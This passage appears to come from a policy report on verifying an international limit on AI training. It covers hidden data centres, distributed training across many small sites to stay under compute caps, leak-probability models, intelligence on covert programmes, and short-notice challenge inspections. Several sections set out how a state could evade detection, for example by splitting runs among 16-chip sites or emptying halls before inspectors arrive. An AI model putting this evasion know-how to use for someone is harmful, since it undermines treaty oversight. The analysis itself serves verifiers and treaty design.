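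A larger project would be easier to notice, but how much easier depends on how efficient its chips are. The scenario's cheating branch has 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents. If these were actual H100s, they would draw 700 MW, most of what this dam produces. If efficiency kept improving at the rate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, chips six years newer would need only about 120 MW for the same computing power.

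Digging is harder to disguise. At Ajman's ratio of 1,000 square metres per megawatt, a 140 MW project would need 140,000 square metres of halls. If the halls were six metres high, builders would have to remove more than 800,000 cubic metres of rock, though denser equipment could reduce that several times over. A fresh heap of rock would still need explaining at a finished dam, but not at one under construction, where builders are moving far more rock than that anyway. The most useful pictures might therefore be years old, from before negotiations began.

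In Plan A, the project still probably fails, largely because it has so few chips compared with the legal projects. A verifier enforcing a much lower limit could not rely on this. In the dam case, a search from outside seems about as likely to miss the data centre as to find it. The verifier probably has a better chance of learning about it from the people who dug the tunnels or delivered the chips.

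### Training spread over many sites

A state can also avoid a conspicuous site by dividing the chips among ordinary ones. The table shows the effect of dividing 100,000 H100s, assuming that each chip draws 1.4 kW and each household 1.2 kW.

| Number of sites | Chips at each | Power at each | Equivalent in households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 140 MW | 117,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 14 MW | 12,000 |
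| 100 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1,200 |
| 6,250 | 16 | 22 kW | 19 |

The total power is the same in every row, but Epoch AI already expects to miss sites below 100 MW. A site in the last row uses less electricity than an ordinary supermarket, so no satellite or grid survey would pick it out.

Until recently, slow connections between sites made it impractical to split a training run across them. In ordinary training, the chips share their results after every step, which takes links thousands of times faster than a household connection. Newer methods need much less bandwidth. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average the changes, and continue from the result. The best-known family of such methods is DiLoCo, first published in 2023, and researchers at Google are still developing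 it.

With averaging, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and each copy adds less as the number of copies grows. Compression loses a little accuracy. A small site also has little memory, so it can hold only a small model, which the project then has to train for much longer than is efficient.

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate the combined cost. It assumes that every site stays within MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents, has an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection, and trains for about two years. The last column below shows how much computation an efficient single-site project would need to produce an equally good model.

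| Size of run, in FLOP | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Two sites that each look legal could break MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP for less than $2 million. A project of 10^26 FLOP would need thousands of sites, and its model would be no better than one trained at a single site with a fifth of the computation. Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every limit proposed or enacted so far, and that the methods for detecting it are falling behind.

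The upper rows are much better supported by evidence than the lower ones. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the record for decentralised training at about 0.1 percent of the size of the leading models. Rahman's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the simulator extends them to as many as 250 times that number. The simulator also assumes that the project never runs short of fresh training data, which is generous at the largest sizes. However, Covenant-72B did better than Rahman had assumed, compressing the data passing between sites by a factor of 146 with hardly any loss. Rahman then raised the simulator's compression setting from 16 to 150. A verifier should expect these costs to keep falling.

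### The traces that remain

Network traffic is probably the least useful sign to look for. In Rahman's simulations, a site could take part in a run of more than 10^25 FLOP while sending and receiving less than 40 megabits a second, which is below the average upload speed of an American home connection. Almost all internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer would see only how much data passed and where it went, and the operator could disguise both. Slowing everyone's connection would raise the cost of a distributed run, but Rahman considers this politically impossible and easy for a rich operator to get around.

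Having many sites creates other risks for the operator. Somebody has to rent each building, install the chips and come back when they fail. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post that came out before Rahman's full paper, argues that an operator with tens of thousands of sites could not be sure that every technician would keep quiet, and that an inspection of one site might expose the rest. MIRI thinks these risks, together with the collection of chips at the start of the agreement, make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a project secret.

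The strength of that argument depends on the number of sites, and Rahman's paper gives far fewer than the blog post. Suppose each site has a one in a thousand chance per year of being discovered, and that one discovery exposes the project. Over two years, a project with 4,706 sites would almost certainly be discovered. The chance would be 18 percent with 101 sites, about 7 percent with 34, and less than half a percent with two. The one in a thousand chance is invented, and the calculation treats the sites as independent, whereas good or bad security would probably affect all of them together. Still, the results suggest that having many sites makes a very large project vulnerable to discovery, but that the number of sites would do little to expose a training run just above MIRI's limit.

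MIRI has changed its draft rule so that a hidden project would need more sites. The original 16-chip limit counted only computing speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the limit and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could. The new rule also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes, which is what 16 H100s have. MIRI expects this to make a hidden project use five times as many sites and cost nearly twice as much. Rahman's later paper gives the same figure for sites but puts the extra cost at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The cap would barely affect honest users, since ordinary research computers have far less memory.

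Rahman also rated six countermeasures separately against private groups and against states. The highest rating against states was medium, which went to the registry of chips with location checks, the memory cap and short-notice inspections. Whistleblower programmes scored high against private groups but low against states, because one country's programme has trouble reaching people inside another country's secret project. That low score is hard to reconcile with the confidence of the blog post, which relies on technicians talking. Rahman concludes more cautiously that no single method defeats a determined state, but that several together could make distributed training detectable again.

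### Whether small sites defeat the search

Critics argue that remote search still fails because a state can always choose sites too small to detect. They are largely right about satellites and power records. Rahman agrees that small sites would be undetectable by heat or electricity use, and adds that a regulator who found one might still be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger project.

The 16-chip site is also an extreme case that a state would have little reason to copy. Such a site appeals to a company because it is legal on its own. A government that has already decided to break the agreement could use fewer, larger sites, and Rahman notes that costs then rise much more slowly. It might not need to distribute the training at all. By the formula that connects chips to FLOP, about 2,000 H100s in one building could complete 10^26 FLOP in two years, using the same 8-bit numbers as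 Rahman's largest run. They would draw less than 3 MW, about as much as 2,300 households. The simulated project with 4,706 sites needs about 75,000 chips to do the same.

The usefulness of remote search depends heavily on the threshold. It can do very little under MIRI's limit, because even a single building that goes far over the limit may be too small to notice. It constrains the state more under a tolerance like Plan A's, which is half a million H100-equivalents. A state that divided that many H100s into 3 MW sites would need more than 230 buildings, each with its own deliveries, staff and repairs. Fewer, larger sites would be easier to see from above. More efficient chips would weaken this constraint too.

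If the verifier finds one such site, Rahman recommends that inspectors first identify as much of the network as they can and then visit all the suspected sites at the same time. The latest version of DiLoCo keeps training when some sites drop out, so closing one would not stop the project and would warn the people running the others.

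## Gather intelligence on people, money and communications

Satellites may miss a data centre inside a dam or an old factory, but people still have to build it, pay for it and run it. Those people could reveal the project, and their messages, payments and career moves leave traces. Intelligence agencies have looked for similar traces of secret weapons programmes for decades, with mixed results.

### What a secret project needs besides chips

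The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. But a secret AI project could manage with up to a few thousand builders at first, and then technicians, guards and perhaps a few hundred researchers.

| What the project needs | How it can give the project away | Why the sign may be weak |
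|---|---|---|
| Researchers | They change jobs, stop publishing or confide in colleagues | AI companies already publish little |
| Technicians | They travel to an odd place and handle the chips | They may not know what the chips compute |
| Builders | They see unusual power and cooling equipment | Many buildings need both |
| Suppliers | Foreign firms keep records of orders | Domestic firms answer to the state |
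| Money | Large payments pass through banks | A government can pay through its own banks |
| Messages | Agencies can intercept them | Most are encrypted |

Scientists have given away a secret project before by ceasing to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. The same clue is weaker in AI. OpenAI published the design and training recipe of its GPT-3 model in 2020, but IFP, an American think tank, describes what companies disclose today as minimal, so one more researcher who stops publishing would hardly stand out.

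A verifier can learn more from job changes, because few people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could help advance the most capable AI. A verifier could keep a list of these specialists and ask the state where each one works. Suppose the list had 10,000 names and 200 of them had joined a secret project. If inspectors met 100 people chosen at random from the list, they would have an 87 percent chance of meeting at least one of the 200, but they would still have to notice that the person was lying.

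The list will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that they will do a substantial share of it, and perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A project that relied on AI systems could keep its human staff very small, leaving fewer people whose resignations, travel or conversations with family might reveal it.

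### Sources, intercepts and payments

A recruited source is an insider who secretly reports to a foreign government. Such a source can expose even a closely guarded project. The American public knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others at the Los Alamos laboratory passed bomb designs to Moscow. A source's job limits what they can reveal. A builder may know only where the site is, while a researcher may know what the chips are for. A defector can speak freely and at length but can't report what happens after leaving the country.

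Agencies can also run sting operations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests having agents pose as recruiters for a covert project or as buyers of its chips. Stings would probably work better against smugglers than against a ministry that chooses its own staff.

Intercepting messages can help even when nobody can read them, because encryption often leaves visible who sent a message, to whom and when. If engineers from several chip companies all begin calling the same unknown office, an agency has a lead to investigate. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have explicitly allowed each side to use its national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, and have forbidden the other side to interfere. They don't legalise recruiting spies, which practically every state punishes.

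At the price MIRI gives for 16 H100s, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. Their electricity would cost roughly $90 million a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and compare them with customs data. It cites a case in which one bank's report of a suspicious transaction led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes how people who trade in nuclear technology use front companies and forged documents but still leave traces in public records.

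These methods work best when money or goods cross a border. A Chinese ministry that pays a Chinese chipmaker through a state bank creates no record that a foreign agency can ask for. Nor would $3 billion stand out in the national accounts, since it is little more than 1 percent of China's official defence budget. The United States could hide the same amount in its classified intelligence spending of around $100 billion a year.

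Secret programmes are often most vulnerable to detection through their foreign suppliers. The CIA recruited Swiss engineers who worked for the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network, which sold equipment for enriching uranium. In October 2003 American and European officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. A secret AI project that needed foreign memory chips or cooling equipment would run a similar risk.

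### Whistleblowers and interviews

An agreement could also let insiders report a violation without becoming spies. Wasil and colleagues propose anonymous channels, legal support, job protection and payment for information that proves correct. The model is a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, including $83 million to three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. Baker and colleagues favour confidential programmes with a narrow scope, which governments should find easier to accept.

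The Merrill Lynch whistleblowers had the government on their side, but if the government runs the secret project, its courts and police will not protect anyone who reports it. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, described Israel's nuclear weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. The United States charged Edward Snowden under the Espionage Act after he revealed secret surveillance programmes in 2013, and he has lived in Russia ever since. An American who told Chinese inspectors about a classified AI project could expect similar charges unless the treaty and American law made an exception.

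Protection would therefore have to come mostly from how the verifier meets people. Wasil and colleagues warn that a state might physically or digitally stop its employees from contacting the verifier, and they suggest regular in-person interviews. If inspectors spoke privately with every engineer at a site twice a year, for the same length of time, a meeting would not mark anyone as an informer. The verifier should choose whom to interview, and it should be able to ask for the same people again so that inspectors would notice if one disappeared.

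Some people would speak only from abroad, and only if their families were safe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, but the government can refuse to let the family leave. In 2002 the United Nations gained the right to take Iraqis abroad for interviews, along with their families, but it had not used that right when war began the next year.

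Interviews can reveal a lie even if nobody intends to inform on the project. If inspectors separately ask twenty colleagues what they worked on last March, honest answers should roughly agree, though a well-prepared group could also give consistent answers. Lie detectors currently add little. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. In the *Plan A* scenario, better lie detectors help convince both governments by 2040 that no covert project exists, but no current device would justify that confidence.

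Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, but Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes against states as low. These programmes cost little, so they are worth having even if Rahman is right. Interviews reach only people the verifier knows about, which may exclude the staff of an unknown site.

### How likely is somebody to talk?

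A simple model gives a sense of the numbers. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon come out. He assumed that each insider has the same small chance of revealing the secret each year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough:

chance of a leak = 1 − e^(−t × φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

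Here N is the number of insiders, p is each person's chance of leaking in a year, t is the number of years, and φ is the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, an FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic tests, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM, with up to 30,000 insiders and six years of secrecy, gave the lowest rate, about 4 in a million. The FBI case, with 500 insiders and also six years of secrecy, gave the highest, about 245 in a million. The table applies both rates to a project that lasts five years.

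| Rate per person per year | 100 insiders | 1,000 insiders | 10,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million (PRISM) | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 245 in a million (FBI laboratory) | 11% | 66% | 99% |

At the lower rate, a project with 1,000 insiders would have about a 2 percent chance of a leak within five years, which is too low for a verifier to rely on.

The published formula had errors. When the number of insiders fell over time, for instance through deaths, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could also fall, which is impossible. Within days, critics in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) criticized both the equations and the input values. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the general formula by adding up the risk year by year. The results for a constant number of insiders did not change.

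A smaller problem remains. The formula treats φ, a probability that can't exceed 1, as the average number of leaks in a year. Even with a million insiders at the higher rate, it gives only a 63 percent chance of a leak in the first year. Multiplying each person's chance of staying silent across all the people and years avoids this:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

For 1,000 insiders over five years, this version still gives 2 percent at the lower rate, but it gives 71 percent instead of 66 percent at the higher rate.

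The value of p matters much more than the choice of formula. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only three cases, all of them exposed. Nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so the true rate may be lower. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted every employee of an agency, though few may have known the secret. Correcting this would raise the rate. If only 1,000 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, the rate per insider would be thirty times higher, and a secret AI project with 1,000 insiders would have a 44 percent chance of a leak in five years.

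*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) adds that arguments of this kind can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. An AI project that automates most of its research might come close to that. Hagen also points out that people often ignore or disbelieve leaks. This matters less if an intelligence agency hears about the leak and can investigate it.

### What spying adds

Grimes left out discovery by outsiders. Foreign agencies don't wait for a random employee to talk; they look for people with access and a reason to help, and they intercept messages and break into computers. If *s* is their chance of getting decisive evidence in a given year, and the years are independent, the two risks combine as follows:

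chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − chance of a leak) × (1 − s)^t

With a 2 percent chance of a leak over five years, an *s* of 5 percent raises the chance of exposure to 24 percent, an *s* of 10 percent raises it to 42 percent, and an *s* of 20 percent raises it to 68 percent. The result depends almost entirely on *s*, and no agency publishes its success rate. Koopmanschap and Barten also find it hard to estimate from public information what agencies could achieve by combining all their methods. The best available evidence is the record of earlier secret programmes.

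### Four programmes that stayed hidden

| Programme | Size | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 30,000 to 60,000 people | About 14 years | A defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Several thousand people, more than 20 sites | About 9 years | A lost war, a defector and inspectors |
| Syrian reactor | One reactor | About 6 years | Photographs from inside |
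| Iran's Fordow plant | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | About 3 years | Western intelligence |

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty that banned biological weapons, which came into force in 1975 and had no provision for inspections. It then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak, but Moscow blamed tainted meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described a programme much larger than Western agencies had imagined. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

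Even at Grimes's lowest leak rate, a programme of this size would have had an 80 to 95 percent chance of leaking within those 14 years. Yet nobody gave other governments a convincing account until Pasechnik did. One case can't establish the true rate, but it may be lower than any of Grimes's figures in a police state with closed borders.

Iraq began working in 1982 on a method of enriching uranium with large electromagnets. The United States had abandoned the method after the Second World War and published much of the technology, so Western analysts were not looking for it and Iraq needed fewer suspicious imports. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha without learning about the effort. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American air planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later identified more than twenty.

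After Iraq's defeat, an Iraqi defector told the Americans about the magnets. In June 1991 inspectors tried to enter a military base near Fallujah, but Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads while lorries carried the equipment away. The inspectors photographed the lorries, and Iraq admitted the programme in early July. Without the war, the programme might have stayed hidden for years longer, so the case counts mostly as a failure of intelligence.

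Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite pictures but could not tell what it was. In early 2007 Israeli agents obtained photographs taken inside it, reportedly by copying them from a Syrian official's computer. Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it started operating.

The clearest success is Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain near Qom. Western intelligence agencies identified it well before it was finished. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about the plant, apparently aware that those agencies had discovered it. Four days later the American, French and British leaders announced what their agencies had found. The plant did not start enriching uranium for another two years.

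Secret information from inside the country seems to have been important in all four cases, though the governments involved have never fully explained how they found Fordow. The four programmes stayed hidden for a total of about 32 years, or one exposure for every eight years of secrecy, and only Fordow was exposed within five years. If a secret AI project faced the same risk each year, it would have a 46 percent chance of exposure within five years, the deadline that a cautious verifier might plan for under *Plan A*.

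This estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out any programme that is still secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also predicts that AI research will be harder to detect than earlier weapons programmes, since only its chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint. However, agencies may now watch AI more closely than they watched Iraq in the 1980s, and an agreement would give them more people to talk to.

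### Evidence that others will believe

A state can plant false evidence as well as hide the truth, for example by sending a false defector or letting a rival intercept messages written to mislead it. Some sources also invent stories for their own reasons, as an Iraqi defector did before the 2003 war. Agencies therefore look for a second source that could not have copied the first. Finding one takes time, and a training run may last only a few months.

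The state will also hunt for spies. China broke up much of the CIA's network there over about two years, beginning in 2010. It killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 sources, according to a New York Times report. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that security services might use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources. AI could also flood agencies with disinformation and make electronic communications less secure. The article concludes that human sources will become more important, though these changes might also make them harder to keep.

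An agency with good evidence may be unwilling to show it, because the details could identify the source. American officials had followed Fordow for years before they made it public, and the IAEA's inspectors could not visit the site in the meantime. Sometimes an agency can protect the source by using the tip to aim a satellite and showing the picture instead. This would work for a large construction site but not for 2,000 chips in an ordinary building.

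Other governments may still not be convinced. When the United States released the Syrian photographs in April 2008, its officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant to extract the plutonium. The IAEA took three more years to reach its own conclusion about the building.

An international verifier has no spies of its own, so it would depend on what member states chose to share. Agencies can collect intelligence without the other side's consent, but third parties find it hard to check, which Baker and colleagues count among its main weaknesses. The Chinese government, for example, would have little reason to believe a CIA report about China, and the US government would be just as skeptical of a Chinese report about the United States. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly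 avoids this problem by supporting separate American and Chinese efforts, so each government could first check for itself. But a government that wants sanctions or an inspection would still have to persuade others.

### Proposals to monitor AI compute

IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring foreign AI computing power. The agencies would combine human sources, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and supply-chain records to try to learn where competitors have large numbers of chips and what those chips are used for. IFP compares this with the way American agencies track nuclear material and support the IAEA's investigations.

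IFP gives two reasons for gathering this intelligence. First, devices that monitor declared data centres are useful only if the other side has no large undeclared ones. Second, governments may want a deal before such devices are ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are working on the technology, and until it matures, intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the checking.

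IFP also recommends watching Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders, semiconductor companies, and the firms that run the laboratories' computer systems. The NSA, the CIA and the FBI would work on Chinese technology in one organisation, where analysts would see the raw reports from both human sources and intercepts. Sharing these reports would help analysts connect a researcher's change of job with an unexplained order for electrical transformers. It would also let one traitor expose more sources, and that risk grows with every analyst who has access.

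The plan would be useful to Washington even without an agreement, since the same information helps enforce export controls. The agencies would need to start early, because recruiting a well-placed source can take years. An agency that waits until the agreement is signed may have no source in place when the state diverts its chips.

IFP also wants American agencies to help AI companies track and mislead foreign spies. This makes sense as a defense against theft, but a Chinese agency checking for a secret American project would encounter the same false leads. It might mistake them for signs of a violation, or learn to dismiss real signs. The treaties' ban on interfering with national technical means doesn't clearly cover this kind of deception, so an AI agreement would have to specify which kinds the parties may still use.

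## Inspect suspect places at short notice

When satellite images, purchase records or a source point to a suspect building, the verifier needs to send someone inside. This is called a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for these inspections, and an AI agreement would probably borrow from them. The convention's inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

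### Asking for an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member state request an inspection of any place under another member's control, and the other state may not refuse. A council of 41 member states can stop the inspection within 12 hours if at least 31 of them vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither of the two states involved may vote.

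National law can weaken this right. In the United States, the owner of a building can withhold consent, and officials then need a criminal warrant under Bureau of Industry and Security rules. The 1998 American law implementing the convention also allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. China would presumably insist that an AI agreement either rule out this exception or give China the same one.

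The requesting state has to describe its concern, but it doesn't have to meet any standard of proof. It can also keep its sources secret, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), a summary of a workshop of 28 experts. Whatever the council sees is likely to leak, so press reports and other public information are the safest evidence to give it. The inspectors need more precise information, which the requesting state can pass to them privately through an observer who travels with the team. In an AI case, the written request might mention an unexplained electrical load and new cooling units, and the observer might tell the inspectors which hall to visit first.

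An agreement between only two states would have no neutral council, so it would need some other protection against frivolous requests, such as a fixed number of visits a year.

### Twelve hours' notice

The requesting state can withhold the exact location until 12 hours before the inspectors land. Under the annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host then has up to 36 hours after the landing to bring the team to the site, and can dispute the boundary of the inspected area for another 72. For an undeclared site, according to a table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), up to 48 hours can pass between notice and the team's arrival at the site, and up to 120 hours between notice and entry. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

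At the gate, inspectors photograph the exits, log the traffic and check vehicles that leave. Until they arrive, the host has to monitor its own exits. According to Tucker, the OPCW considers this procedure "utterly lacking in credibility". Inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site. During a trial inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift, and the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large lorries carrying drums. An AI agreement would need a stricter rule, because one person can carry a chip.

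The next table compares these times with the time needed to empty a building, assuming that two people take 20 minutes to disconnect a server with eight H100s and load it onto a lorry. There seems to be no published figure for this, and the time may be quite different for newer machines.

| Chips in the building | Lorry loads | Time with 10 pairs of workers | Time with 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
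| 2,000 | 2 | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 | 42 hours | 8 hours |
| 100,000 | 100 | 17 days | 3.5 days |

With 48 hours' warning, the state could empty the two smaller buildings before the inspectors arrived. It probably couldn't empty the largest in time, and satellites could photograph the lorries carrying the equipment away. Emptying a building would also stop the training run, and the state would need another site with enough power and cooling to restart it.

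A state may get more warning than the official notice period. If it has only one site to hide, it can guess the location as soon as it hears that someone has requested an inspection. Travel also takes time. In the workshop's fictional case, scheduled flights had room for only 20 of the 30 inspectors each day. As of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

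For AI, it would make more sense to station inspectors permanently in both countries, with visas and aircraft already arranged. A team based in several Chinese cities could reach most large industrial sites within a few hours. A two-hour warning would still leave time to remove some chips, but not to clear out a building that held 10,000 of them.

### What remains in an empty hall

Chips are much easier to remove than the equipment that supports them. The removal times below are rough estimates, and no published exercise seems to have tested whether inspectors could recognise an emptied AI hall.

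| What remains | Time to remove it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Substation and transformers | Weeks or months | The building could draw a great deal of power |
| Power feeds to each rack | Days or weeks | Racks of H100 servers can need about 40 kW each, while ordinary server racks often use 5 to 10 kW |
| Chillers, pumps and pipes | Weeks | The hall had to lose a matching amount of heat |
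| Network cabling | Hours or days | H100 clusters usually have about one fast link per chip, while an ordinary server needs only one or two |

The power feeds and cabling are the most useful evidence because they help distinguish AI chips from ordinary computers. A substation shows only that somebody planned to use a lot of electricity. Meter readings would show whether they did, if inspectors could trust the meter. If a building used a steady 14 MW of power for six months and almost none once notice of the inspection arrived, the host would have to explain where the machines went.

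An empty hall may have an innocent explanation. The owner may be waiting for a delivery, which inspectors can check by asking the supplier, preferably a foreign one, about the order. Or the owner may have moved its chips to a monitored site when the agreement took effect, which inspectors can check against the register of declared chips. But they can't prove how many chips an empty hall once held, because a hall with equipment for 10,000 might have held 2,000, or none.

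### Inside the building

At the site, inspectors have to negotiate with the host over what they may see. Under managed access, the host can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room. If the host keeps something covered, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object is harmless, for instance by lifting part of the cover.

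Most of these rules would suit an AI inspection. If the law forbids keeping AI chips outside monitored sites, inspectors only need to find out whether the machines contain such chips and how many there are. They can do this with the screens off and the storage drives locked away. The exception is the right to cover computers, which the convention specifically mentions. An AI agreement would have to let inspectors uncover racks of their choice and open some of the machines.

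The host can also offer access to a random selection of rooms. In the workshop's case, the inspectors were allowed into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. They would have a 33 percent chance of choosing a room with forbidden equipment if it filled only one, and a 74 percent chance of choosing at least one if it filled three. Several participants thought that the inspectors should first have walked past all 15 rooms with the doors open and then chosen five. That would work even better for AI, because a hall of working servers is loud and hot, and a glance through the door would rule out most offices and storerooms.

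AI inspectors would need some skills that chemical inspectors lack. An engineer who can identify a processor under its cooling plate would be more useful to an AI team than a diplomat, but in 2002 the OPCW did not recruit specialists in examining computers. It also had few interpreters who knew technical vocabulary, and during an exercise in Brazil the inspectors understood only about 75 percent of what they heard.

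The inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office and a final one about a month after the inspection. They must describe how much access they received as well as what they found. The council then decides whether the state broke the treaty. The process can take about 12 days from notice to preliminary report. A site with 100,000 H100s would need 29 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so this is fast enough to be useful if weeks of diplomatic argument don't delay the request.

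Tucker expects inspectors to find suspicious inconsistencies more often than proof. An inspection may also be inconclusive because the request was too vague to guide the search or because the two sides could not agree on access. In both cases, the report would be a poor basis for clearing the state.

### Powers that go unused

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW, and there is no sign of a request since. The table below compares the convention's rules with three others.

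| Type of inspection | Who decides | Warning | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member, unless three-quarters of the council object | 12 hours before the team lands | Never |
| IAEA special inspection | The agency, in consultation with the state | Negotiated | Romania invited one in 1992; North Korea refused one in 1993 |
| IAEA complementary access | The agency | Usually 24 hours, or 2 hours during another visit to the same site | More than a hundred times a year |
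| Nuclear test-ban inspection | At least 30 of 51 council members have to approve | Up to six days after the request | Never, because the treaty is not in force |

The Additional Protocol, the stronger nuclear safeguards agreement, gives inspectors complementary access, which is narrower than a challenge inspection. At a place the state has not declared, inspectors are mostly limited to taking environmental samples, and a state that can't admit them may offer a nearby location instead. But Baker notes that the political barrier to such visits is much lower than under the older agreements. Most visits are routine checks, so the agency can ask for one without accusing the state of cheating.

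Governments are reluctant to request a challenge inspection because the request is an accusation. The accused state may retaliate with its own request, and the evidence behind the accusation may expose a spy. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused state can claim that they cleared it. The longer governments go without requesting an inspection, the more drastic a request seems. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States, but none of these accusations led to an inspection. The workshop's participants thought that one or two inspections a year would be healthy, though they couldn't say who should request the first.

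The OPCW's staff can't order a challenge inspection themselves, because only member states may start an investigation, as the head of the OPCW (2025) reminded them. Governments have preferred specially negotiated missions, most of all in Syria. After a chemical attack killed about 43 people in Douma in 2018, Greengarden (2020) argued for a challenge inspection in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, but no government requested one. In May 2026 inspectors reported dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in Syria (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By then Syria had a new government, which supported the search.

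Money is another obstacle. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its share. An AI inspectorate that depended on American and Chinese contributions could lose much of its staff if either country stopped paying, even if neither formally refused an inspection.

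The IAEA's experience suggests that short-notice visits should be routine. If each side had to make a certain number every year, a visit to a particular factory would be much less insulting, and inspectors would get regular practice.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

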